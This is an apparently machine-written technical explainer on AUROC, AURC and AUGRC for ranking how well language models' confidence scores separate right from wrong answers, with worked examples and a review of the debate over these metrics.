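# AUROC and risk-coverage metrics for ranking how well language models know when they are wrong

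## What do AUROC and the risk-coverage curve compute?

AUROC and the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) measure how well a language model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. A model can write a fluent answer to a factual question whether or not the answer is true, so developers attach a confidence score to each answer. The score should be high when the answer is right and low when it is wrong.

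AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. AURC, the area under the risk-coverage curve, is the error rate among the answers a model still gives after withholding its least confident ones, averaged over every possible cut-off. A higher AUROC is better, as is a lower AURC. Unlike AUROC, AURC also depends on how many questions the model gets wrong, so the two metrics can rank the same models differently.

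### Selective prediction

Both measures assume a system that may decline to answer. In selective prediction, each answer has a numerical confidence score, and the system gives the answer only when the score passes a threshold. Otherwise, it abstains.

To evaluate such a system, researchers have the model answer every question in a test set, and a person or a program grades each answer right or wrong. They then sort the answers by confidence score. Because every answer is graded, including those the system would have withheld, they can work out how the system would have performed at any threshold.

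The threshold usually reflects how serious a mistake would be. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) uses a scoring rule that makes this explicit. At a threshold of 0.85, a right answer earns 0.15 points, a wrong answer loses 0.85 and an abstention earns nothing. On average, answering scores better than abstaining only if the chance of being right is above 85 percent.

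A single cut-off may look too crude a rule for deciding what to withhold, but there is a proof that nothing more elaborate would do better. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, considered three goals that a designer might have:

- to minimise total cost when each abstention has a fixed price
- to answer as many questions as possible while keeping the error rate under a ceiling
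- to make as few errors as possible while answering at least a fixed share of the questions.

The same kind of rule solves all three. The system answers when the probability of error is below a cut-off, abstains when it is above, and chooses at random when it is exactly at the cut-off. The designer does not need to know these probabilities, because any score that ranks answers by their probability of error leads to the same decisions once the cut-off is adjusted. Real confidence scores only approximate that ranking, and AUROC and AURC are two ways of measuring how good the approximation is.

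### Where the confidence score comes from

One source of confidence scores is the model's own token probabilities. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each possible next token. A researcher can combine the probabilities of the tokens in an answer into a score. A researcher can also show the model its answer, ask whether it is correct, and compare the probabilities of "True" and "False" as the next token. Terven and colleagues did this with Qwen3-14B, a model with about 14 billion parameters.

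A second source is agreement among repeated samples. The researcher asks the model the same question several times and counts how often the answers have the same meaning. This can catch answers that the model makes up afresh each time, but it can miss an error that the model repeats, as Terven and colleagues point out.

The simplest way to get a confidence score is to ask the model in the prompt how sure it is, as a percentage. Terven and colleagues review earlier work in which these percentages were often too high.

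The confidence score can come from outside the answering model. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) used a language model to break scientific claims and questions into separate conditions, and a second model to compare each condition with sentences of evidence. The confidence score was the largest gap between support and contradiction among the conditions that the conclusion depended on. AUROC and AURC apply to any of these scores because they require only one number and one grade per answer.

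### Coverage and selective risk

Two quantities describe what happens at a threshold *t*. Coverage is the share of questions that the system answers. Selective risk is the error rate among those answers. For a test of *n* questions,

$$\text{coverage}(t) = \frac{\text{answers with a score of at least } t}{n}$$

$$\text{selective risk}(t) = \frac{\text{wrong answers with a score of at least } t}{\text{answers with a score of at least } t}$$

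When the system answers every question, coverage is 1 and selective risk is the ordinary error rate. This equals one minus base accuracy, which is the share of questions the model gets right when it must answer all of them. Selective risk is undefined at coverage 0 because the system has given no answers from which to compute an error rate.

Terven and colleagues report both quantities for two scores applied to the same answers to 2,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA. The first score was Qwen3-14B's own true-or-false probability, adjusted on separate data. With this score, the system answered 20.2 percent of the questions and got 23.0 percent of those wrong. The second score came from a selector they trained, a version of the same model tuned to predict whether an answer is right. With the selector's score, the system answered 30.9 percent of the questions and got 14.5 percent of those wrong.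 Since the answers were the same, the whole gain came from the score. The figures combine two thresholds and, for the selector, three training runs, and the grader accepted only exact matches with a reference answer.

That comparison is easy because the selector did better on both measures. More often, lowering the threshold produces both more answers and more errors, so a single pair of numbers is not enough to tell which score or model is better. Researchers therefore plot the results at every threshold and summarise the curve.

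A small example shows how. Model P answers ten questions. Sorted from the most to the least confident, its answers are

R R R W R R W R W W

where R is right and W is wrong. Its base accuracy is 0.6. The table follows the threshold downwards, so that the system gives one more answer in each row.

| Answers given | Latest answer | Coverage | Selective risk | Share of right answers given | Share of wrong answers given |
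|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | R | 0.1 | 0 | 1/6 | 0 |
| 2 | R | 0.2 | 0 | 2/6 | 0 |
| 3 | R | 0.3 | 0 | 3/6 | 0 |
| 4 | W | 0.4 | 1/4 | 3/6 | 1/4 |
| 5 | R | 0.5 | 1/5 | 4/6 | 1/4 |
| 6 | R | 0.6 | 1/6 | 5/6 | 1/4 |
| 7 | W | 0.7 | 2/7 | 5/6 | 2/4 |
| 8 | R | 0.8 | 2/8 | 6/6 | 2/4 |
| 9 | W | 0.9 | 3/9 | 6/6 | 3/4 |
| 10 | W | 1.0 | 4/10 | 6/6 | 4/4 |

The coverage and selective risk columns make up the risk-coverage curve. The last two columns make up the ROC curve.

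### From the ROC curve to AUROC

The ROC curve plots the share of right answers given, on the vertical axis, against the share of wrong answers given, on the horizontal axis. With a perfect score, the curve rises straight to the top before moving right, because the system gives every right answer before the first wrong one. With a score unrelated to correctness, the curve stays close to the diagonal, and the area under it is about 0.5.

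Model P has four wrong answers, so its curve moves to the right in four steps of width 1/4. The height of the curve at each step is the share of right answers that the system has already given: 3/6, 5/6, 6/6 and 6/6. The area is therefore

$$\frac{1}{4}\left(\frac{3}{6}+\frac{5}{6}+\frac{6}{6}+\frac{6}{6}\right) = \frac{20}{24} \approx 0.833$$

Counting pairs gives the same result. Six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The wrong answer in fourth place has three right answers above it, the one in seventh place has five, and the last two have six each, so 3 + 5 + 6 + 6 = 20 of the 24 pairs are in the correct order. The two methods agree because each step of the curve belongs to one wrong answer, and the step's height is the share of right answers ranked above that answer.

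The general formula, for a model with $n_R$ right and $n_W$ wrong answers, is

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{(\text{pairs with the right answer higher}) + \tfrac{1}{2}(\text{tied pairs})}{n_R \, n_W}$$

A model that gets everything right or everything wrong has no such pairs, and hence no AUROC.

AUROC came to machine learning from signal detection and medicine. In *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, Hanley and McNeil (1982) explained to radiologists that the area under the curve is the probability of correctly ranking a random pair of one diseased and one healthy patient. In their example, one reader rated 109 brain scans on a five-point scale from "definitely normal" to "definitely abnormal". Pairing each of the 51 diseased patients with each of the 58 healthy ones gives 2,958 pairs. A pair scored 1 if the diseased patient's scan had the higher rating,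 one half for a tie, and 0 otherwise. The scores totaled 2,642, and dividing by 2,958 gives an area of 0.893.

That study compared sick and healthy patients, whereas the AUROC of a confidence score compares the model's own right and wrong answers. A system that detects disease could have both kinds of AUROC, one for telling sick patients from healthy ones and one for telling its own correct diagnoses from its incorrect ones. Psychologists call the second kind type-2. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, describe how to draw a type-2 curve for a person who answers questions and rates their confidence in each answer from 1 to 4. The researcher first counts ratings of 2 and above as "confident", then 3 and above, then only 4, and each split gives one point on the curve. Fleming and Lau favour the area under this curve over simpler correlations between confidence and accuracy,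 because a general habit of giving high or low ratings can distort the correlations but in theory does not affect the area. Every AUROC of a language model's confidence score is a type-2 AUROC.

### From the risk-coverage curve to AURC

The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage. Model P's curve stays at zero for the first three answers, jumps to 1/4 at the fourth, falls to 1/6 after two more correct answers, and ends at 4/10. Curves for small tests are usually jagged because one wrong answer near the top of the list is a large share of the answers given so far. With thousands of questions, the curve is much smoother.

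AURC is the mean of the selective risks in the table:

$$\frac{1}{10}\left(0+0+0+\frac{1}{4}+\frac{1}{5}+\frac{1}{6}+\frac{2}{7}+\frac{2}{8}+\frac{3}{9}+\frac{4}{10}\right) \approx 0.189$$

In general, with the answers sorted from most to least confident and $e_i$ equal to 1 if the *i*-th answer is wrong and 0 if it is right,

$$\text{AURC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} e_i$$

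The inner sum counts the errors among the first *k* answers, dividing by *k* gives the selective risk, and the outer sum averages over all values of *k*. Franc and colleagues interpret the result as an estimate of the error rate a user should expect if someone picks the coverage at random, with every level equally likely. For Model P that is about 19 percent, compared with 40 percent if it must answer everything. Few users pick their coverage at random, so the figure describes the curve as a whole and may be far from the error rate at the threshold a particular user needs.

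The formula can also run error by error. Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, showed that AURC is a weighted error rate in which the weight of each answer depends only on its rank. A wrong answer in place *k* enters the selective risk at that point and at every later one, so it adds

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{1}{k}+\frac{1}{k+1}+\dots+\frac{1}{n}\right)$$

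to the total. Model P's errors in places 4, 7, 9 and 10 add about 0.110, 0.048, 0.021 and 0.010. More than half of its AURC thus comes from the single wrong answer in fourth place. Had that error been in first place it would have added 0.293, more than all four do now.

### Order and calibration

Both calculations used the confidence scores only to order the answers, then worked from the resulting string of Rs and Ws. Halving all the scores therefore leaves both results unchanged, as does any other transformation that keeps the order and creates no ties. Terven and colleagues applied such a transformation when they turned the model's raw true-or-false score *z* into a probability with a function of the form σ(α*z* + β), where σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1, and α and β are constants that they fitted on separate questions. As long as α is positive, the adjustment can change which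 answers pass a fixed threshold of 0.85, but it cannot change their order, so AUROC and AURC stay the same.

Calibration, by contrast, concerns the values of the scores. A model is well calibrated if about 80 percent of the answers it gives 80 percent confidence are right, and likewise at every other level. If Model P put 99 percent on its first answer, 98 on its second and so on down to 90 on its tenth, it would be badly overconfident, since only six of its ten answers are right. Its AUROC would still be 0.833 and its AURC 0.189.

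### Where the risk-coverage measures came from

Machines that can decline to answer were studied long before language models. Chow (1957) assigned separate weights to errors, rejections and correct readings in character recognition, so that the best design would depend on how much worse a misreading was than no reading. In 1970 he analysed the trade-off between errors and rejections. The resulting rule, as Franc and colleagues state it, is to abstain whenever the expected loss from the best available answer is greater than the loss from rejecting. Someone has to set the loss from rejecting, which is hard when a mistake and an abstention do different kinds of harm.

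El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, focused on the trade-off between risk and coverage. They called the practice "selective classification", defined coverage and risk as above, and asked which combinations of the two a learning algorithm could guarantee. For instance, a user who wants at most 2 percent errors might ask how many cases the system could handle within that limit. Their analysis assumed an idealised setting in which some rule available to the algorithm classifies every case correctly. Their curve marked the limit of what was achievable, and they did not use the area under it to rank models.

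*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) applied the approach to deep neural networks, which include language models. Its method let a user set a desired error rate, and the network then rejected as many images as necessary to meet that rate with high probability.

A year later, Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018), in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*, proposed the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) as a measure of confidence scores. They also proposed E-AURC, which subtracts the AURC of a perfect ordering of the same answers. Their example was an image classifier tested on 10,000 pictures from CIFAR-100, a standard set of small photographs in 100 categories. Its error rate was about 29 percent when it labelled every picture and about 6 percent when it labelled only the half on which it was most confident. They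 treated ranking separately from calibration, arguing that good methods for calibrating a ranked score already existed and that ranking was the core task.

They also said that the field had no agreed way to measure a ranking. One recent study of image classifiers had used AUROC, and another had used measures that treat the scores as probabilities. The field still has no single standard. Zhou and colleagues call AURC the leading metric for selective classifiers. In October 2026, however, Terven and colleagues chose AUROC to measure how well their scores ranked a language model's answers.

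## Why does AUROC ignore how often a model is right, and is that a flaw?

AUROC is the share of pairs, each made of one right and one wrong answer, in which the right answer ranks above the wrong one. A model with 900 right answers and 100 wrong ones produces 90,000 such pairs, and so does a model with 100 right and 900 wrong. Other proportions can produce a different number of pairs, but AUROC divides by that number, so the proportion of right answers doesn't directly affect the score.

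Suppose a researcher duplicates each of the four questions that Model P got wrong, and the model gives each copy the same wrong answer with the same score. Model P now has six right and eight wrong answers, so its base accuracy drops from 0.6 to 0.43. The number of pairs doubles from 24 to 48, and the number in the correct order doubles from 20 to 40, so AUROC stays at 0.833. AURC rises from 0.189 to 0.325 because the copies raise the error rate among the answers given.

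Base accuracy determines how many answers are right and how many are wrong, but AUROC depends only on how the scores are distributed within each group. Each axis of the ROC curve uses only one group, whereas selective risk combines both.

AUROC needs at least one correct and one incorrect answer, so it can't be used to rank a model that made no mistakes. That model's AURC is 0, the best possible value.

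AUROC is undefined for a model that gets everything wrong, but one right answer is enough to define it, and if that answer has the highest score, AUROC is 1. Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues (2025), in *PredictaBoard*, designed a benchmark for language models with this problem in mind. Each entry pairs a language model with an "assessor", a separate predictor that estimates whether the model will succeed on a question without seeing its answer. The researchers point out that ranking entries by the assessor's performance alone would put a language model that always fails at the top, because its failures are perfectly predictable. Their main metrics therefore combine the model's accuracy with the quality of the assessor's predictions, and they use AUROC only to describe the assessor.

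### When errors are rare

Medical statisticians have had a similar argument about rare diseases. In medicine, AUROC compares sick patients with healthy ones, so it ignores how common the disease is, just as the AUROC of a confidence score ignores how common errors are. Some researchers consider AUROC misleading when one group is much smaller than the other.

Their worry also applies to confidence scores. Suppose two models each answer 1,000 questions, and each has a threshold that withholds 90 percent of its wrong answers and 10 percent of its right ones. Both thresholds correspond to the same ROC point, and the two models' full ROC curves could be identical.

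| | Base accuracy 0.98 | Base accuracy 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers withheld | 18 of 20 | 450 of 500 |
| Right answers withheld | 98 of 980 | 50 of 500 |
| Share of withheld answers that were right | 84% | 10% |
| Selective risk | 0.2% | 10% |

AUROC does not measure how the results of withholding answers differ between the two models. Most of the answers withheld by the more accurate model were right, so a person who checks them will mostly find false alarms. The less accurate model's withheld answers are nearly all errors, but one in ten of the answers it gives is still wrong.

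Van Calster, Collins and colleagues reviewed 32 performance measures in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) and found "no grounds to call AUROC misleading". The acceptable number of false alarms depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does, which AUROC is not meant to measure. The rarity of a disease doesn't determine how harmful it is to miss a case either.

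Van Calster and colleagues do not, however, treat a high AUROC as proof that a model is useful, whether the disease is rare or common. Their example is ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. In data from 894 women, it had an AUROC of 0.91. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave the AUROC at 0.91, but doctors who followed the new figures would advise even women at extremely high risk against advanced surgery. They recommend reporting AUROC together with a calibration plot and a measure of clinical utility.

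*On Fixing the Right Problems in Predictive Analytics* (2024) makes the bolder claim that AUROC values can be safely compared between data sets with different base rates, whereas accuracy values cannot. It cites work in which classifiers that performed identically got very different accuracies when the classes became more skewed, while their AUROC stayed the same. This is the same invariance as in the copied questions, where only the proportions changed.

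Two language models of different accuracy rarely differ only in how many answers they get wrong. In medical diagnosis, a patient has a disease or does not, whichever model the doctor uses, so two models tested on the same patients face the same two groups. When AUROC is applied to a language model's confidence scores, the groups are the model's own right and wrong answers. A more accurate model has fewer wrong answers, but those answers may also be to different questions and have quite different scores.

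### Changing which answers are wrong

AUROC is unaffected by the number of errors only if the new errors have the same distribution of scores as the old ones. Otherwise it can rise or fall. If Model P's least confident right answer, which ranks eighth, becomes wrong and all the scores stay the same, AUROC rises even though the model gets fewer answers right. If the most confident answer becomes wrong instead, base accuracy drops by the same amount, but AUROC falls sharply.

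| Version of Model P | Base accuracy | Pairs in correct order | AUROC | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.60 | 20 of 24 | 0.833 | 0.189 |
| Every wrong answer copied | 0.43 | 40 of 48 | 0.833 | 0.325 |
| Eighth answer made wrong | 0.50 | 23 of 25 | 0.920 | 0.222 |
| First answer made wrong | 0.50 | 16 of 25 | 0.640 | 0.481 |

Ding, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation*, based their case against AUROC on the kind of change shown in the third row. Their experiment, like the others in the dispute that followed, used image classifiers and is several years old. They trained a DenseNet, a 100-layer neural network, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, and it correctly labelled 95.30 percent of the 10,000 test pictures.

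They then defined altered versions called DenseNet-*m*. Each has the same confidence scores as the original and gives the same labels, except that it mislabels the *m* pictures that the original labelled correctly with the least confidence. At any confidence threshold, the altered network therefore answers on the same pictures as the original and gets at least as many wrong, so a user has no reason to prefer it.

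| Right answers made wrong (*m*) | Accuracy (%) | AUROC (%) | AURC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.30 | 93.71 | 0.438 |
| 20 | 95.10 | 94.17 | 0.439 |
| 100 | 94.30 | 95.80 | 0.456 |
| 300 | 92.30 | 98.08 | 0.605 |

AUROC improved with every step, while accuracy and AURC got worse. The AURC figures only make sense as percentages, because the original network was wrong on 4.70 percent of the pictures, and even a random ordering would give an AURC of about 0.047 as a fraction. An AURC of 0.438 percent is 0.00438 as a fraction.

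Counting pairs explains the rise. The original network had 9,530 right and 470 wrong answers, which make about 4.48 million pairs, and an AUROC of 93.71 percent means that about 282,000 of them were in the wrong order. When the 300 least confident right answers become wrong, each new error forms a pair with each of the 9,230 remaining right answers. All 2.77 million of these new pairs are in the correct order, because the remaining right answers have higher scores. The change also removes the pairs between the 300 changed answers and the 470 original errors, and some of those pairs were in the wrong order.

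By the same count, AUROC could not have risen above 98.02 percent for *m* = 300 or 95.63 percent for *m* = 100, even if all 141,000 of the pairs that disappeared had been in the wrong order. The published values are slightly higher than these limits, so the exact figures call for some caution, but the direction of the effect does not depend on them.

Ding and colleagues concluded that AUROCs can be compared fairly only when the underlying predictions are the same, and that using AUROC to compare different models implicitly encourages designers to reduce accuracy. They proposed AURC as the main metric for selective prediction.

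They also proved that, for two models with the same accuracy, one ROC curve is better everywhere if and only if the corresponding risk-coverage curve is better everywhere. If one model has a lower selective risk than the other at some coverage, it has given more right answers and fewer wrong ones at that coverage. Both models have the same total numbers of right and wrong answers, so the first is also better on both axes of the ROC plot. This narrows the dispute, but the theorem does not cover curves that cross.

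Ding and colleagues found a similar result in networks they had not altered. As the networks got larger, AURC improved but the area under the precision-recall curve got worse. This curve plots the share of flagged answers that are wrong against the share of all wrong answers that are flagged. As Van Calster and colleagues note, the area under it depends on how common the class being detected is, which here is wrong answers. Larger networks make fewer errors, which lowers the area even if their ranking ability is unchanged. The finding is therefore weak evidence about AUROC.

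### The reply

Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023) compared 523 classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and defended AUROC in *What Can We Learn from the Selective Prediction and Uncertainty Estimation Performance*. They accepted that AUROC rises in the DenseNet experiment, and the account of the pairs above follows theirs. But they objected to the experiment's design and interpretation, and offered evidence from real models.

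They object to the design because changing the predictions would also change the confidence scores. An image classifier computes a probability for each category, picks the most probable category, and usually uses that probability as its confidence score. The label could change while the score stayed exactly the same only if the network's outputs shifted in a very particular way.

This objection is fair for the experiment as a whole, because a less accurate network would normally also lose some confident right answers and gain right answers elsewhere. But it is weaker for unconfident answers, the only ones that Ding and colleagues altered. A network that puts 41 percent on "cat" and 40 percent on "dog" needs only a slight shift to choose "dog", and its highest probability would still be about 41 percent. A language model's accuracy can also fall without any change to its answers or scores.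 If a stricter grader rejects some of its least confident answers, AUROC rises just as it did for DenseNet-*m*.

Galil and colleagues also argued that the rise in AUROC reflects a real improvement. If *m* is large enough, every right answer scores higher than every wrong one, and AUROC reaches 1. A user could then avoid all errors by setting the threshold between the two groups. Such a model might answer few questions, they wrote, but it would notify the user when it knew the answer.

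The altered model does separate its right answers from its wrong ones better, as AUROC indicates. It is no more useful to someone who can set a threshold, though. To give Model P an AUROC of 1 by this method, its fifth, sixth and eighth answers have to become wrong, leaving

R R R W W W W W W W

With a threshold after the third answer, the altered model and the original Model P give the same three right answers and no errors. If each answers six questions, the original makes one error and the altered model makes three. The altered model's AUROC is perfect only because the right answers that the original ranked too low are now wrong, and AURC worsens from 0.189 to 0.371.

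Their evidence from real models suggests that AUROC does not generally favour inaccurate ones. Across all 523 classifiers, the Spearman correlation between AUROC and accuracy was 0.03. It compares two rank orders and runs from −1, for exactly opposite orders, to 1, for identical ones, so there was almost no overall relationship. If lower accuracy tended to raise AUROC, the correlation should have been clearly negative. The model with the highest AUROC had the fourth-highest accuracy.

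However, the correlation of 0.03 across all the models hides strong correlations between AUROC and accuracy within groups of similar design. Among 31 vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, the correlation was 0.84. Among 28 XCiT models, it was −0.68, and among 28 XCiT models trained by distillation, in which a network learns from another network's outputs, it was 0.60. Across all the groups it ranged from −0.96 to 1.0, although the most extreme values came from groups of four to nine models. A developer who compares versions of one design may therefore find that AUROC consistently rises or falls with accuracy. The overall correlation rules out a general tendency for AUROC to favor inaccurate models, but it is of little use for predicting how any particular pair will compare.

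The result also depends on the confidence score. In *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, Cattelan and Silva (2023) changed the scores of 84 ImageNet classifiers without changing their predicted labels. They replaced the highest probability with the network's largest raw output, after centring the outputs and dividing them by a measure of their overall size. They tuned this measure for each classifier on 5,000 images and tested the new score on 45,000 others. The ranking improved appreciably for 58 classifiers, and the rest could keep their original score.

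One of the classifiers, EfficientNet-V2-XL, had the lowest AUROC in the survey by Galil and colleagues. Its AURC, rescaled so that 0 is a perfect ordering and 1 a random one, improved from 0.44 to 0.17. Once every classifier used the best available form of its confidence score, the more accurate classifiers also tended to rank their own errors better. Cattelan and Silva measured this with the rescaled AURC, so their result doesn't directly correct the 0.03, but it suggests that the missing relationship was partly due to poor confidence scores in some accurate models.

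### Comparing different models

Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues (2020), like Ding and colleagues, objected to comparisons between models. In *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning*, they argued that AUROCs for separating a model's right answers from its wrong ones cannot be directly compared between models. Each model has its own classification problem, because models differ in which answers they get right. They accepted the comparison for many tests in which a model has to spot pictures unlike its training data, because the two groups of pictures are the same for every model.

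Pacchiardi and colleagues take nearly the opposite view for language models. They say AUROC can "seamlessly" compare assessors for models of different accuracy, because a perfect assessor scores 1 and a random one 0.5, however often the model is right. The Brier score, the mean squared difference between predicted probabilities and actual results, has no such fixed scale.

AUROC has the same end points for every model, but the values in between can be easier for some models to reach than others. If one model's errors are mostly wild guesses with low scores and another's are plausible mistakes with high scores, the first model can reach an AUROC of 0.9 more easily, even if the method that produces its scores is no better. Ashukha and colleagues are right that comparing AUROCs across models does not isolate the quality of the scoring method, but "incomparable" is too strong. Saying that one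 model orders 90 percent of its pairs correctly and another 80 percent accurately describes how each score performs on its own model's answers, and that can be informative.

The problem can arise even when a researcher compares scoring methods on one model, because some methods change the model's answers as well as its scores. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of methods that add dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network, or that train the network towards a different objective. A method that lowers accuracy this way may add easily detected errors, and so get a higher AUROC than one that leaves the answers unchanged. The same could happen with a language model if training it to express doubt also made its answers worse.

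Comparing scores on the same set of answers, as Terven and colleagues did with their trivia answers, avoids this problem. Base accuracy is then the same for every score, so ignoring it does no harm.

When the systems being compared give different answers, whether AUROC is suitable depends on what a researcher wants to learn. Galil and colleagues point out that AURC may improve because the answers are better or because the ranking is better, which makes it a poor guide for someone trying to improve only the confidence score. Jaeger and colleagues want to prevent undetected errors. A system can do that by making fewer errors or by catching more of them, so they want one measure that counts both. Their approach is the better starting point for choosing which model to use, because AUROC alone could favour DenseNet-300 over the original network, even though the original is at least as good at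 every threshold.

Reporting accuracy beside AUROC would reveal the loss in that case. But as Jaeger and colleagues note, it would not settle the choice between a model with higher accuracy and one with higher AUROC, because someone would still have to decide how much weight to give each. Some researchers report both kinds of measure. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026), for example, evaluates several confidence scores for an X-ray classifier with both AUROC and AURC. Jaeger and colleagues recommend AURC as the primary metric because its formula already determines how much accuracy counts relative to ranking.

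## How do risk-coverage summaries combine accuracy with ranking?

AURC depends on accuracy because it averages selective risk over all coverages. Two reference cases show how much accuracy matters: a confidence score unrelated to correctness, and a score that ranks every right answer above every wrong one.

### Random and perfect ordering

Let *e* be the error rate when the model answers everything, which is one minus base accuracy. If the scores are unrelated to correctness, the answers given at any coverage are a random sample of all the answers, so their expected error rate is *e*. The risk-coverage curve is then flat on average, and the expected AURC is also *e*.

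With a perfect ordering, selective risk is 0 until the system has given all its right answers, which happens at coverage 1 − *e*. At any higher coverage *c*, the right answers still amount to 1 − *e* of the questions, and the other answers given are all wrong. Selective risk is therefore 1 − (1 − *e*)/*c*, and the area under the curve is

$$\int_{1-e}^{1}\left(1-\frac{1-e}{c}\right)dc = e+(1-e)\ln(1-e)$$

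The logarithm is negative, so the result is below *e*. When errors are rare it is close to *e*²/2.

| Error rate | AURC, random ordering | AURC, perfect ordering | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.050 | 0.001 | 0.049 |
| 10% | 0.100 | 0.005 | 0.095 |
| 20% | 0.200 | 0.021 | 0.179 |
| 30% | 0.300 | 0.050 | 0.250 |
| 40% | 0.400 | 0.094 | 0.306 |
| 80% | 0.800 | 0.478 | 0.322 |

A model that is wrong 5 percent of the time and has confidence scores unrelated to correctness gets an AURC of 0.050. A model that is wrong 30 percent of the time but scores every correct answer above every wrong one gets the same AURC. The first model can answer every question with a 5 percent error rate, but no confidence threshold would lower that rate. The second can answer 70 percent of the questions without error, and better confidence scores could not lower its AURC any further.

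The formula for perfect ordering holds for large tests. Model P's example has only ten questions and four errors, so a perfect ordering gives an AURC of 0.113 instead of the formula's 0.094. Model P's own AURC is 0.189, which is between 0.113 and the 0.4 expected from a random ordering.

### How much each error counts

The random choice of coverage in the interpretation by Franc and colleagues amounts to two draws. The first picks a number *k* from 1 to *n*, with every value equally likely, and the system gives its *k* most confident answers. The second picks one of those *k* answers at random, and AURC is the probability that this answer is wrong.

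An error at rank *r* has a weight equal to the sum of 1/*k* from *k* = *r* to *n*. This weight is largest at the top of the list because a highly ranked answer is among the *k* answers for almost every value of *k*, and is more likely to be picked in the second draw when *k* is small. On a test of 1,000 questions, the weight is 7.49 for an error at the top of the list and 0.69 for one in the middle, so correcting the top error lowers AURC by about as much as correcting eleven errors near the middle.

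Zhou and colleagues showed that these sums average exactly 1 over all ranks. In a large test, the weight of an error is close to ln(1/*c*), where *c* is the coverage at which the system first gives that answer. The weight is 1 at a coverage of about 0.37, so errors among the most confident 37 percent of answers count for more than they do in the ordinary error rate, and the rest count for less. An error that first appears at a coverage of 0.9 has about a tenth of its ordinary weight.

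The weight at the top of the ranking grows without limit as the test gets larger. It is 5.2 for 100 questions and 9.8 for 10,000, although a single error is also a much smaller share of the larger test.

### Generalized risk and AUGRC

Confident errors weigh so much because selective risk divides by the number of answers given, which is small at the top of the list. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, argued that this division makes sense at one chosen threshold but not in an average over all thresholds. Once a system has accepted a patient's scan, selective risk is the probability that its reading is wrong. To compare whole systems in advance, they argued, evaluators should measure undetected errors as a fraction of all incoming cases, including those the system rejects.

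They therefore replaced selective risk with generalized risk, the share of all questions that the system both answers and gets wrong:

$$\text{generalized risk}(t)=\frac{\text{wrong answers with a score of at least } t}{n}$$

Generalized risk is selective risk multiplied by coverage. When Model P answers six of the ten questions, one answer is wrong, so its selective risk is 1/6 and its generalized risk is 1/10. Lowering the threshold never reduces generalized risk, because a right answer adds no error and the denominator is fixed.

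The area under the curve of generalized risk against coverage is called AUGRC, and lower is better. It also has an interpretation in terms of two draws, but here both come from the whole test. The first answer sets the threshold, and AUGRC is the probability that the second is wrong and has the higher score. That can happen in two ways:

- Both answers are wrong, which has probability (1 − acc)², where acc is base accuracy. Either one is equally likely to have the higher score, so this case contributes half of that.
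- The first answer is right and the second is wrong, which has probability acc(1 − acc). The wrong answer then has the higher score with probability 1 − AUROC.

Adding the two gives the formula that Traub and colleagues derive by integration:

$$\text{AUGRC}=(1-\text{AUROC})\,\text{acc}\,(1-\text{acc})+\tfrac{1}{2}(1-\text{acc})^2$$

For Model P, with an AUROC of 20/24 and an accuracy of 0.6, this is 0.04 + 0.08 = 0.12. Counting the 100 possible pairs of draws from its ten answers gives the same result. In 16 pairs both answers are wrong, and half of those count, which gives 8. In 24 pairs the first answer is right and the second is wrong, and the wrong one ranks higher in 4, for a total of 12 out of 100. Averaging Model P's ten generalized risks directly gives 0.14, because a wrong answer exactly at the threshold then counts fully rather than by half. The difference is *e*/(2*n*), which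 is negligible in a large test.

Traub and colleagues describe AUGRC as the probability that two random answers are both wrong, or that one is wrong and ranks above the other, which is right. That probability is twice AUGRC, because it counts each pair in both orders. Their formula is correct, and it limits AUGRC to at most one half, even for a model that gets everything wrong.

A random ordering gives an AUGRC of *e*/2, and a perfect ordering gives *e*²/2. An error at rank *r* adds (*n* − *r* + 1)/*n*², so its weight falls linearly from the top of the list to the bottom. The table compares the weights in a test of 1,000 questions. Dividing a weight by 1,000 gives the amount the error adds.

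| Rank of the wrong answer | Weight in AURC | Weight in AUGRC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.49 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 4.66 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 2.31 | 0.90 |
| 500 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 900 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

In AUGRC, an error at the top of the confidence ranking counts twice as much as one in the middle. The two measures weight low-confidence errors almost identically and differ mainly in how they weight errors in the top half of the ranking.

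### Where AURC and AUGRC disagree

AUGRC depends only on accuracy and AUROC. It therefore ranks different confidence scores for the same set of answers in the same order as AUROC does. It improves whenever accuracy or AUROC rises and the other stays the same.

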